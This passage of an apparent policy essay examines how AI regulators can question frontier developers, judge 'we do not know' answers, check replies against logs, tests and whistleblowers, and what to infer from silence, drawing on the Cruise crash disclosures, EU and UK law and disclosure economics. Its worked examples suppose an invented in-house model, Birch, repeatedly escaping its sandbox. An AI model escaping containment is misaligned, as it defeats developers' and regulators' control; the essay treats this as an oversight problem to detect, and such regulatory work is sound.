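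The danger depends on which details are disclosed, though. A thief can't do much with the news that a model escaped six times, but could do a lot with the software flaw it used. The developer can put counts, dates and outcomes in its written answer and offer to show officials the flaw on its own premises or over a shared screen. Ofcom already expects to watch some tests by screen-sharing. In the Vivendi case, the company had to send sensitive personal data separately and in encrypted form, and officials agreed to view some documents in a virtual data room. The developer needs the regulator's agreement to such an arrangement, because withholding the details on its own leaves part of the question unanswered.

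### Four kinds of "we don't know"

"We do not have this information" can mean at least four things. The examples below again involve the invented developer that sells one model, Alder, and uses another, Birch, only in-house.

| What the developer means | Example | What it should normally send |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | Nobody can tell how many people have used a downloaded copy of Alder to write malware | An explanation and any indirect evidence |
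| Not recorded | Testers saw Alder escape in January but wrote nothing down | What the testers remember, and why they kept no record |
| Not recorded in that form | The company counts escapes by month but not by model | The monthly figures, and a split by model if the underlying records allow one |
| Could be found with work | Birch's escapes are in raw computer logs that two engineers could count in a month | The count, or a request for more time before the deadline |

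Developers have the strongest excuse in the first case and the weakest in the last. Wahl agreed with the General Court that a company may have to compile data it holds but need not supply data it doesn't. He also thought the Commission couldn't require a company to collect information from others. A developer would therefore have to count the escapes in its own logs, but not survey everyone who had downloaded Alder.

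The courts have not settled how much information the Commission can make a company compile. HeidelbergCement argued that it had no duty to prepare and process information for officials, but the Court of Justice annulled the request without deciding that point. Agence Europe's *Commission information requests excessive* (2015) reports that Advocate General Wahl found the required format of the answers too restrictive. A developer could reasonably object to rebuilding its incident database to fit officials' spreadsheet, but different column headings wouldn't justify sending nothing.

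Absolute impossibility is hard to establish. Vivendi claimed that it couldn't produce documents held by the group that controls it, but it weakened that claim by producing them during the case. In Australia, Wheelahan treated the work involved in answering as a point in X's favour when considering the penalty, but not as an excuse for the breach.

### Must a company create information it lacks?

In Britain, a developer must sometimes provide information it doesn't have, because Ofcom can require a company to obtain or generate information, for instance by running a test. Ofcom said in its draft guidance that if a company told it informally that information was unavailable, Ofcom might use its formal powers to confirm this or to require the company to generate the information. Meta objected that Ofcom could order a company to produce something Ofcom already knew the company couldn't produce,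 and so expose the company to penalties and criminal liability.

In its final answer, in February 2025, Ofcom addressed much of the objection. It accepted that companies won't always have information or be able to generate it. Ofcom may still send a formal notice, because a company has a legal duty to answer a notice accurately but no such duty in an informal conversation. Ofcom won't penalise a company that accurately explains what information it lacks and what searches it made.

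Meta and Ofcom could still disagree about whether a company can generate the information. Suppose a developer says it can't measure how often Alder helps with cyberattacks because no reliable test exists, and Ofcom's specialists think an imperfect test would do. Ofcom says it will generally discuss a test with the company beforehand and send a draft notice, so they can argue the point before the developer risks a penalty. Ofcom must also use its power proportionately, which would help a small company facing an expensive test.

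Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information but doesn't expressly let it order a developer to run a new test. Officials can instead demand access to the model and test it themselves. A developer may also have had a separate duty to create the information. For example, if it says it never evaluated a model with systemic risk, the answer may be adequate, but it also reveals a breach of the duty to evaluate.

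### What a credible "we do not know" contains

The Commission itself has lost a case over such an answer. A *New York Times* journalist asked for text messages that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had exchanged with the head of Pfizer in 2021 and 2022. The Commission replied that it held none.

In *Matina Stevi and The New York Times Company v European Commission* (2025), the General Court held that an institution's reply that it doesn't have the requested documents is presumed true, but that the person asking can rebut this presumption with relevant and consistent evidence. The institution must then give a plausible explanation of why it doesn't have the documents. Showing that it lacks them on the day it replies isn't enough, since it may have held them earlier.

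The journalist had interviews suggesting that the messages existed. The Commission said it had searched again thoroughly, but she complained that it hadn't said where it looked or whether it had checked von der Leyen's phone. The court found that the searches didn't provide "a credible explanation" for the missing messages, according to The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen loses court fight over secret Pfizer texts* (2025).

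That case concerned the public's right to see official documents, so it doesn't bind an AI developer. But it would be hard for the Commission to call the same standard unfair if it were applied to a developer. Together with Ofcom's advice to describe searches, the standard suggests that a credible "we do not know" should state who looked, where they looked, why no record exists, what the nearest available evidence is and when the missing information will be available.

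Suppose a regulator asks how often Birch escaped from January to June, and Birch's team began logging escapes only in April. The developer could write:

"We do not know how many times Birch escaped from January to March. From 7 to 9 September, Birch's test lead and two security engineers searched the incident log, the network records and the team's messages. They found no count, because the test environment did not log outgoing connections until 1 April. Our hosting company's bills show outgoing traffic on 11 test days before then, though some of it may have been legitimate. From April to June we logged three escapes. The hosting company is restoring its own records for January to March, and we will send a count by 31 October."

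An official can act on nearly every sentence of this answer. For example, the list of searches shows that nobody checked the backups. The official can also learn from the reason given whether the log never existed or somebody deleted it. That can matter in Britain, where a company commits an offence if it intentionally destroys information to keep it from Ofcom. The bills don't show how many escapes there were, but 11 days of unexplained traffic would make "probably none" a poor guess.

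A dishonest developer could invent all of this, but that would be riskier than saying "we have no data", because the regulator could ask the hosting company for the bills. An honest explanation from a small start-up may be only two sentences long, if one person ran every test and kept no notes. For either company, the excuse gets weaker with time. A developer that says in September that it has fixed its logging can't credibly give the same explanation for the following year.

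## How can a regulator write the questions and check the answers?

A regulator can word its questions so that a developer can evade them only by leaving a visible gap or lying. It can then compare the replies with evidence that the developer didn't prepare for the regulator. No AI case yet shows the whole process in public, so the fullest example comes from vehicle safety, in what the driverless taxi company Cruise told officials after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023.

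### Rewriting a weak question

Suppose an official wants to know about outside testing and asks, "Do independent experts test your models?" The invented developer that sells Alder and uses Birch only in-house could truthfully reply, "Yes, leading experts test our models." A stronger version would be a short form:

> 1. List every version of every model that you sold or used in-house at any time from 1 January to 30 June 2026, one per row.
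> 2. Did an outside tester evaluate this version before you first released or used it? Answer yes or no.
> 3. If yes, name the tester and give the dates of the test.
> 4. If yes, explain what the tester examined. If no, explain why there was no test.
> 5. Is there anything else we need to know to avoid drawing a false conclusion from this form?
>
> "Model" includes models that no customer can use. An "outside tester" is a person or organisation that you neither employ nor own. If you cannot fill a box, write "not known", "not applicable" or "withheld", and give the reason. A named director must certify the form after asking every team that runs a model.

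The developer's honest answers to the first four questions might look like this:

| Version | Outside test? | Tester and dates | What the tester examined, or why there was no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 2.0 | Yes | A university laboratory, 3 to 28 November 2025 | Whether the model helps with cyberattacks |
| Alder 2.1 | No | Not applicable: no test | We thought the changes from 2.0 were too small to need one |
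| Birch 1.0 | No | Not applicable: no test | We send out only the models that we sell |

"Leading experts test our models" was true of one version in three, and the developer has since replaced that one.

The list of versions keeps the developer from silently narrowing the question, because it has to enter Birch or send a false list. The yes-or-no question prevents generic answers, because a paragraph on the value of outside expertise doesn't fit in a box that takes one word. The explanation helps the regulator judge how much weight to give a "yes". It needs its own box because a thin explanation, like many of X Corp's, is easier to miss in a block of prose.

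Without the definitions, the developer could leave out Birch by arguing that a "model" is something it sells, or count a consultancy it owns as independent. The definition of "independent" would still accept a tester that gets nearly all its income from the developer, so an official who cares about that has to ask about the tester's income. The fixed period limits the answer to models in recent use, so the developer can't offer a thorough test of a retired model or a plan for the next one.

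Requiring a reason for each empty box gives the regulator a claim it can check. Officials can ask who looked if the developer writes "not known", or ask for the legal ground if it writes "withheld". The certificate gives one senior person the authority to question every team and a personal reason to do so, although a busy director may still sign without reading.

Ofcom normally sends a company draft questions so that the company can comment on the wording and on how long the work will take. But a draft also gives the company time to lobby for a narrower definition or destroy evidence, so Ofcom may skip it in enforcement cases. Ofcom may also skip the draft for simple requests, repeated questions, and notices that go to many companies at once.

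### What precise questions cost

Precise questions create more work for both developers and regulators. A developer with 12 versions would have to fill in 36 boxes beside its list for a question it could previously have answered in a sentence. If ten developers did the same, officials would have to read 360 boxes for one question out of perhaps thirty.

Before using its powers, Ofcom considers the cost to the company, its own capacity to process the reply, and whether it can get the information elsewhere. It may send some companies a shorter set of questions. It can also stagger deadlines, so that a company first sends what it has on file and gets more time for figures it has to produce. A central team tracks how many notices each company has received, which helps Ofcom set realistic deadlines.

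The more serious drawback of a narrow form is that the regulator learns only about what it thought to ask. For example, the developer may have refused the university laboratory's request for another month with Alder. Questions 1 to 4 would not reveal that, so the form needs question 5. Question 5 is vague, and many developers will answer "no", but a company that does so has made a statement it may regret if the refusal becomes public.

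The regulator can also start with an open conversation about what records exist and what worries the developer's staff, then write the form. This takes longer but is probably better for a new subject.

### Checking an answer against other evidence

Comparing developers' replies is the easiest check. If nine developers report between three and 20 sandbox escapes in six months and the tenth reports none, the tenth may have the best sandbox, run the fewest tests or interpret "escape" the most narrowly. Officials can't tell which from the number alone, but they know which developer to question first. The comparison works only if all ten answered the same question under the same definitions.

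Comparing one company's answers over time catches other problems. eSafety could have learned little from X's count of its trust and safety engineers without the earlier figure. The regulator has to keep its wording stable for this to work, because fixing a badly worded question later makes new answers harder to compare with old ones.

Officials can also ask for the records behind an answer, and they should choose which ones, because a company will pick its tidiest files. Suppose a developer has 200 incident files and its summary misdescribes 20 of them. If officials draw 20 files at random and compare them with the summary, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one that was misdescribed. However, a developer that wants to hide an incident can leave it off the list from which officials draw. Sampling from records that a computer numbers automatically, such as support tickets, helps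 because a deleted ticket leaves a gap in the numbers.

A regulator can get some of the evidence from people outside the company. Organisations that a model attacked have their own network records, and businesses that build on the model see it fail. The Commission learned of General Electric's undisclosed turbine from a customer who wrote to it. Ofcom's listed sources include other regulators, complaints from the public and data bought from specialist firms.

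When the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, the Commission launched one tool for whistleblowers in the industry and another for users who want to report illegal conduct in confidence, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). An employee could reveal that Birch exists, which officials couldn't learn from the developer's reply, however closely they read it. But employees may have a grudge or know only some of the facts, so officials would do best to treat a tip as a reason to request a particular document.

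Interviews are useful when so many people have handled a written reply that nobody seems responsible for it. Ofcom can interview certain people connected with a service it regulates. AP reports that the European Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. The Commission's express power to interview covers only AI systems, so a model developer's engineers might be entitled to refuse.

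In Britain, Ofcom can require a company to appoint a "skilled person", an outside expert who reports on a particular matter. The company must give that person reasonable help. Such a report suits questions that need weeks of work inside the company, such as whether its incident log is complete. It is also expensive, which Ofcom takes into account. An expert the company has hired may hesitate to embarrass it, so the regulator should set the questions and see the full report.

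### Testing the model directly

Officials can check claims about how a model behaves by running the model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. Mondaq describes this as the step up from an information request.

Article 2 of the European Commission's July 2026 procedural rules sets out how much access it can demand. This can include:

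- the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its source code
- the computers that run it
- the means to inspect and change the system's internal state while it is working
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The Commission's formal decision must specify the access it wants and the deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so a developer can't technically comply by providing a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

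Access at employee level lets officials test the model without its safeguards, which they can't do with the public product.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what officials do with the model, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the developer could see the test questions and fix the specific weaknesses they test for before the results were out. But if the model's weights leaked, the developer would have less evidence of how it happened without those logs. The rules require outside experts to keep what they see confidential and to maintain proper security, and the developer can object to an expert who lacks the required independence or competence.

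Britain's approach is less intrusive. When Ofcom watches a test over a shared screen, the company's staff operate the system, and Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice. Ofcom can supply the test material, which makes it harder for the company to choose easy examples. It can also ask for the same test again after the company says it has fixed a problem.

Test results vary by chance, so a small difference from the developer's figure proves little. Suppose a developer reports that 2% of attacks get past Alder's safeguards, and officials make 300 independent attempts of the same kind. If the developer is right, officials should expect about six successes, but they would get nine or more about 15% of the time, so nine wouldn't contradict the report. Twenty-four would almost never happen by chance. Even then, the developer might have tested a different version or tested against older attacks,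 and officials should rule that out before calling the answer false.

Testing is much less useful for questions about the past. Officials with complete access to Birch could test how readily it escapes today, but they would need logs and witnesses to learn how many times it escaped between January and June.

### What Cruise told regulators

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching roughly 7 miles an hour.

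Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what it had told officials. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), an engineer posted news of the dragging on an internal channel at 3.45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met with regulators that day.

Three regulators needed the facts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety nationwide. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies that carry paying passengers in them. The CPUC described its phone call with Cruise in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

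| Date in 2023 | Who heard from Cruise | What Cruise disclosed about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, 10.30 am | NHTSA, by video call | Nothing in words. An employee paused the video at the impact, and the connection was poor |
| 3 October, 11.30 am | DMV | Nothing in words. Several employees believed they had played the whole video; the DMV said it ended when the taxi first stopped |
| 3 October, about 12.30 pm | CPUC, by phone | Nothing. Cruise said the taxi had stopped immediately on impact |
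| 3 October, 2.37 pm | NHTSA, in a written report | Nothing |
| 3 October, 3.30 pm | City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, with no technical trouble. Cruise confirmed the movement when officials asked about it |
| 10 October | NHTSA, in a second report | Nothing. Cruise wrote that there were no updates |
| 19 October | CPUC, in written answers | The attempt to pull over, but not the dragging. The attached video showed it |
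| 3 November | NHTSA, in a third report | Cruise wrote that the taxi had pulled "the individual forward" |

NHTSA had emailed a request for the video just as the first meeting was ending. Cruise sent it at 1.40 pm, nearly an hour before filing a written report that left out what the video showed. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

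On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras. Cruise, citing technical problems internally, prepared a version with six views that left out the low front cameras, which showed the second movement most clearly. Because the DMV had specified nine, its officials could see at once that the six-view version was incomplete, and Cruise uploaded the nine-camera video the same day.

The law firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also found that Cruise had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed its taxi for the first collision. Staff had planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself". The firm concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead, but it recorded second-hand accounts of employees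 saying afterwards that they were lucky the DMV hadn't noticed.

The reviewers didn't interview the regulators, and they worked for both Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that their report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own.

In November 2024 the company admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That account is harsher than the review's and hard to reconcile with it, although a company may also admit a charge to avoid a trial. The CPUC didn't need to determine the company's intent, because its ruling explained that a company can mislead it by omitting essential facts,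 whether or not it means to.

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1.5 million, and two years of extra reporting, which NHTSA could extend to three |
| Federal prosecutors | A $500,000 criminal fine, under a three-year agreement that let them revive the charge if Cruise broke its terms |
| CPUC | $112,500 |
| DMV | Suspension of the permit for driverless operation from 24 October 2023 |

The fines add up to $2,112,500. Cruise first offered the state $75,000, but a CPUC judge asked why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details. Claims Journal (2024) reported in June that Cruise would pay that sum, $112,500. The suspension probably hurt Cruise more than all the fines. Within three months, the company had paused its driverless service everywhere and announced that it would cut 24% of its workforce.

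### Which checks would have caught the omission?

NHTSA's form required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", which clearly covered the dragging, but some Cruise employees thought they had to describe only the collision. A closed question would have ruled out that reading: "Did the vehicle move again after it first stopped? If so, how far, and was anyone touching it or underneath it?" The paralegal who wrote the first report said he didn't know about the dragging, but he would have had to find out or guess to answer this question.

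Separate boxes might have prevented the error in the second report. The paralegal asked colleagues in one message whether there were any updates on the incident and, in particular, any news of the woman's condition. A colleague replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA that there were no updates.

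Requiring a senior signature may not prevent omissions. Company policy required the deputy general counsel and the communications director to approve the first report. The draft went to them and another lawyer, and someone changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed whether to mention the dragging, even though the deputy general counsel had recognised its importance that morning. The third report was better because the chief legal officer, prompted by General Motors, asked whether the earlier ones had covered the second movement. A certificate is more likely to work if it states which questions the signer asked staff.

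The original recording revealed the omission. NHTSA had asked for the recording without waiting to see whether the written account was suspicious. An AI regulator could similarly routinely request the raw logs of an escape along with the developer's description.

Officials could also have found the problem sooner by talking to one another. By the afternoon of 3 October, the city's fire department had information that the DMV and the CPUC apparently lacked. In its settlement offer, Cruise promised to send its California collision reports to the CPUC and NHTSA at the same time, so that both would have the same account from the start.

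### Who can do this work at the AI Office?

Quinn Emanuel took three months to review one crash, with full access to the company's staff and documents. The AI Office must supervise about ten developers of advanced models, and it has far fewer people than reviews like that would need.

The office's AI safety unit has 40-odd people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a count of 36 in late July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, gave 37. On any of these counts, the unit has about four officials for each developer, and they also have other duties.

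AP reported that the office was adding 38 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the safety and compliance units at 71 people combined, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. The reports don't make clear how far these figures overlap. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission still faced criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

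Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has recruited some strong specialists, including people from Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. The office has had more trouble hiring leaders. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, is an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety.

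The scientific panel can fill some of the gaps. It has 60 members, serving two-year terms from June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. The European Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, without the public call it normally uses to find outside experts. The Commission must still consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Because the field is small, this may count against some of the people who know the models best.

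## What may a regulator infer from silence?

When a developer leaves a question blank, officials may still have to decide how safe its model is. Economists have an argument, called unraveling, for treating silence as the worst possible answer, but it holds only if everyone knows that the company has the information. American trade officials may assume the worst about a company that withholds figures, but only after showing that it could have done more to answer.

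### Why silence should mean the worst

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score, and anyone can check a score once the developer discloses it. If readers assume that a silent developer has the average score of 50, every developer above 50 gains by disclosing. Those that stay silent now average 25, so readers lower their assumption to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then gain by disclosing, which lowers the silent developers' average to 12.5, and so on until readers assume that a silent developer scores 0.

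In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gave the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller will say only that there are "at least six apples" inside, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The economist Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year. The reasoning applies to vague numbers as well as blank answers, so a developer that reports "fewer than ten escapes" probably had nine.

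Grossman asked whether the law needs to require disclosure at all. If buyers already treat silence as the worst answer, a law against lying would be enough. But he assumed that checking a claim costs nothing, as with the weight of a diamond. He contrasted this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. The claim "our safeguards are industry-leading" is also too vague. He also assumed that buyers know the seller has the information, and AI regulators often can't be sure that a company has the information they request.

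### How many developers can hide?

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. His answer, as Kevin Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

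The same model shows how many AI developers could hide. Let q be the share of developers that truly lack the information, and suppose that they average 50, like developers in general. The others know their scores and stay silent if they score below some threshold T. Writing t for T/100, the silent developers are:

- the share q that don't know, with an average score of 50
- the share (1 − q)t that know and hide, with an average score of 50t.

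A developer exactly at the threshold gains nothing by speaking or by staying silent. Its own score, 100t, must therefore equal the average score of everyone who is silent:

100t = [50q + 50(1 − q)t²] / [q + (1 − q)t]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives t² = q(1 − t)². Taking the square root of both sides gives t = √q(1 − t), and so:

T = 100 × √q / (1 + √q)

For every 100 developers, the formula gives these results:

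| Developers that truly don't know | Score below which the others hide | Developers that hide | Total silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 21 | 71 |
| 20 | 31 | 25 | 45 |
| 4 | 17 | 16 | 20 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

When only four developers in 100 lack the information, another 16 have it but stay silent to hide bad results. An official who accused all 20 silent developers of hiding bad results would be wrong about four of them, and could not tell from their silence which four.

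A duty to keep records helps because it lowers q. As q falls from 20% to 4%, the threshold falls from 31 to 17, so a developer that scores 5 gains much less by saying nothing. The number of developers that hide results can still rise, as it does from 21 to 25 between the first two rows, because some developers that start keeping records discover results they would rather not share.

The formula also assumes that developers lack information by chance. Careless developers probably test less. If so, developers that lack the information are less safe than average, and silence should get a lower score. A developer can also skip a test because it fears the result. A duty to keep test records doesn't help with that unless the law also requires the test.

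A developer that has the answer may still have an innocent reason for silence, because disclosing it could harm the developer. Smith covers this case too. If disclosing harms a developer as much as losing 10 points would, those scoring below 20 stay silent. A developer scoring 20 would be left with 10 after disclosing, which is also the average score of the silent developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that describing internal security and monitoring could create security problems. It adds that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to weak safeguards. An outsider can't tell which reason explains a blank answer. Answering a regulator in confidence should harm a developer less than publishing, so security is a weaker excuse for withholding an answer from a regulator.

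A developer can also hide bad results without leaving anything blank. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes how someone with a poor trading record can pretend to have a shorter one. Similarly, a developer that ran 20 tests and failed eight could send only the 12 it passed, and an official who didn't know about the others would see a perfect record. A missing test date can also be revealing. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) presents a model in which people with fresh information pay to certify its age, while those with sufficiently stale information don't. By that logic, an undated test result is probably an old one.

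Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. Smith cites research finding that models of this kind can't explain how often managers forecast bad results, and suggests managers may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late. Discord's frank answer to eSafety about livestreams is also hard to explain as an attempt to look good.

### Do readers distrust silence enough?

Unraveling also requires sceptical readers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. They also asked both players about their beliefs.

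Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Suppose every developer knows its score on the scale of 0 to 100, but readers assume that a silent developer scores 40. Developers that score below 40 then stay silent. Their true average is 20, so readers overrate them by 20 points on average, and the least safe developers benefit most.

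Officials may be warier than players in a game, but they seldom find out what a blank answer concealed, so they have little chance to learn from experience. Unusually, X Corp sent eSafety a second reply that filled many of the gaps in its first. A regulator could record what eventually emerges about each unanswered question and use that record to judge later blanks. If developers behave like the senders in Jin and colleagues' study, they would also withhold less from a regulator known to be sceptical.

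### How American trade officials fill a gap

Anti-dumping law has the most developed legal rule for missing answers. Dumping means selling goods abroad at an unfairly low price. The US Commerce Department sends questionnaires to foreign producers and uses their figures to calculate a dumping margin, which determines the extra duty on their goods. A producer with worse-than-average figures would gain by withholding them if Commerce used an average in their place.

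In 1998 Commerce asked Nippon Steel, a Japanese producer, for a figure to convert the estimated weight of its steel into actual weight. The company first replied that Commerce didn't need it. In January 1999 it said that it never weighed the steel and had "no way of calculating" the figure. On 19 February, Commerce provisionally assigned the affected sales the highest margin it had calculated. Nippon Steel sent the figure three days later and blamed its earlier answer on a staff misunderstanding.

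Commerce refused to accept the late figure. A trade court sent the case back three times and finally ordered Commerce to use the company's number, but an appeals court reversed that order. The Federal Circuit's *Nippon Steel Corporation v. United States* (2003) explains how Commerce may reach what trade lawyers call "adverse facts available". Together with a related section of the statute on faulty replies, it gives roughly these steps:

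1. Commerce tells the company what is wrong with its reply and, where practicable, gives it a chance to fix the problem.
2. If information is still missing, Commerce must fill the gap with other facts, whatever the reason for the gap.
3. To go further, it must show that a reasonable company would have known it had to keep the information.
4. It must also show that this company either failed to keep the records or failed to make its "maximum effort" to find and supply the information.
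5. It may then choose, from the facts available, ones that count against the company.

The second step involves no blame, and Commerce can stop there. According to the Federal Circuit, Commerce can't draw an adverse inference "merely from a failure to respond", but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to hide anything. The test allows for honest mistakes, but not for carelessness or poor record-keeping.

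Courts have applied this rule in 2,066 decisions, according to OpenJurist's *19 U.S.C. § 1677E*, and the safeguards affected some of them. In *Ta Chen Stainless Steel Pipe Inc v. United States* (OpenJurist), Commerce gave a Taiwanese exporter the highest margin available. The trade court initially sent the case back because Commerce had breached the rule on faulty replies.

Commerce also used an adverse inference against Nippon Steel in a later case because the company hadn't supplied sales data from some of its American affiliates. Trade Law Daily's *Commerce Failed to Show Exporter Didn't Act to Best of Ability* (2024) reports that a judge sent the decision back in October 2024 because Commerce hadn't properly considered how Japanese law limited the company's power to collect the data. Commerce had begun the review nearly five years earlier, in December 2019, according to the U.S. Court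 of International Trade.

The consequences can be severe. A single failed request led to an adverse inference against the German steelmaker Salzgitter, which received a margin of 22.9%, according to FindLaw. Trade Law Daily's *CAFC Upholds Use of AFA on Nail Exporter* (2024) reports that Commerce gave Unicatch, a nail exporter that didn't correct incomplete cost information, a margin of 78.17%. That figure came from the petition that started the case. American competitors write these petitions and have reason to claim high margins. The appeals court upheld the figure after considering two sales by another exporter.

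### Should AI regulators be able to assume the worst?

The provisions on information requests in the EU's AI Act and in the British and Australian online safety acts don't expressly let a regulator presume a missing fact. They rely instead on penalties for bad answers. The European Commission has a power closer to the American one under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation of 2022. If a company doesn't cooperate, the Commission can decide the case on the facts available, and the result may be worse for the company than if it had cooperated.

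An AI regulator needs no special power to treat an unanswered question as a reason to ask again, interview a whistleblower or test the model, because it can do these things without assuming what the answer would have been. It is harder to decide whether the lack of an answer can itself help prove that the model is unsafe.

The best argument for allowing an adverse inference from silence is that developers may otherwise gain by evading questions. Suppose the invented developer that sells Alder won't disclose how often attacks get past the model's safeguards. The real figure is 9%, and the developer expects officials to restrict sales if they find out, so it might prefer a penalty for not answering. Suppose also that officials have three outside estimates of 2%, 4% and 9%. If they chose among them neutrally, they might use 4%, and the developer would gain from its silence. An adverse inference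 would let them use 9%, so the developer would gain nothing. American legislators likewise said their rule was meant to stop a company from getting a better result by not cooperating.

This works less well if the real figure is 20%, because Alder can then still hide the true rate by staying silent. Trade officials can take a very high figure from a petition, but a regulator would have to guess at a failure rate for Alder. For some questions, such as how many times a developer's in-house model escaped, there may be no outside estimate at all.

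The main worry is that regulators will draw adverse inferences against companies that are merely small or confused. "Maximum effort" means something different for a start-up with seven staff than for a steel giant with a legal department. The American test also depends on what records a reasonable company would have known to keep, and AI developers haven't had the decades that importers have had to learn this. A company that credibly says it doesn't know, and explains how it searched, shouldn't face an adverse inference merely because a better-organised rival had the figure.

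The presumption of innocence is a further obstacle to imposing a fine, because a fine punishes the company, whereas an anti-dumping duty formally corrects a price. The EU's courts apply the presumption in competition cases that can end in fines, so they would probably expect the Commission to prove an AI Act breach too. The presumption still allows some inferences from silence. In *Murray v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a court may draw conclusions from a suspect's silence when the other evidence clearly calls for an explanation, but said that a conviction can't rest solely or mainly on silence. Murray was a criminal suspect, and a company would probably get less protection. Even so, if a developer lawfully refuses to answer a question because the answer would be a confession, treating the refusal as a confession would defeat the purpose of the right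 to refuse.

The case for an adverse inference is strongest when the law already required the developer to keep the missing record, and when officials use the inference to decide what to do next rather than to prove a breach. For example, a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice must keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations. If it can't produce any for a model on sale, officials could fairly assume that the testing was inadequate and insist on a new test, which the developer could rebut the assumption by passing. Officials would have much less reason to assume the worst about a missing figure that developers were never told to record.

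### Silence under New York's hiring law

A regulator can't infer much from silence if it doesn't know who was required to disclose information. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor check the tool each year for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool.

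*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. A regulator can't infer from the missing audits that the other 373 employers, about 95%, were breaking the law. Some may have used no tool that required an audit, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover the one they used.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement or other factors. An employer could reason that its managers give the software's score and the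 interview equal weight, and publish nothing. Outsiders can't see how managers weigh the two.

In terms of Dye's model, nobody outside knew q. Either most or only a few of the 373 employers could have had nothing to report, and the number of missing reports would have been the same.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection made things worse by relying mainly on complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The department had received very few complaints and hadn't checked whether its system was picking them up, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department. Receiving so few complaints was therefore poor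 evidence that employers were obeying the law.

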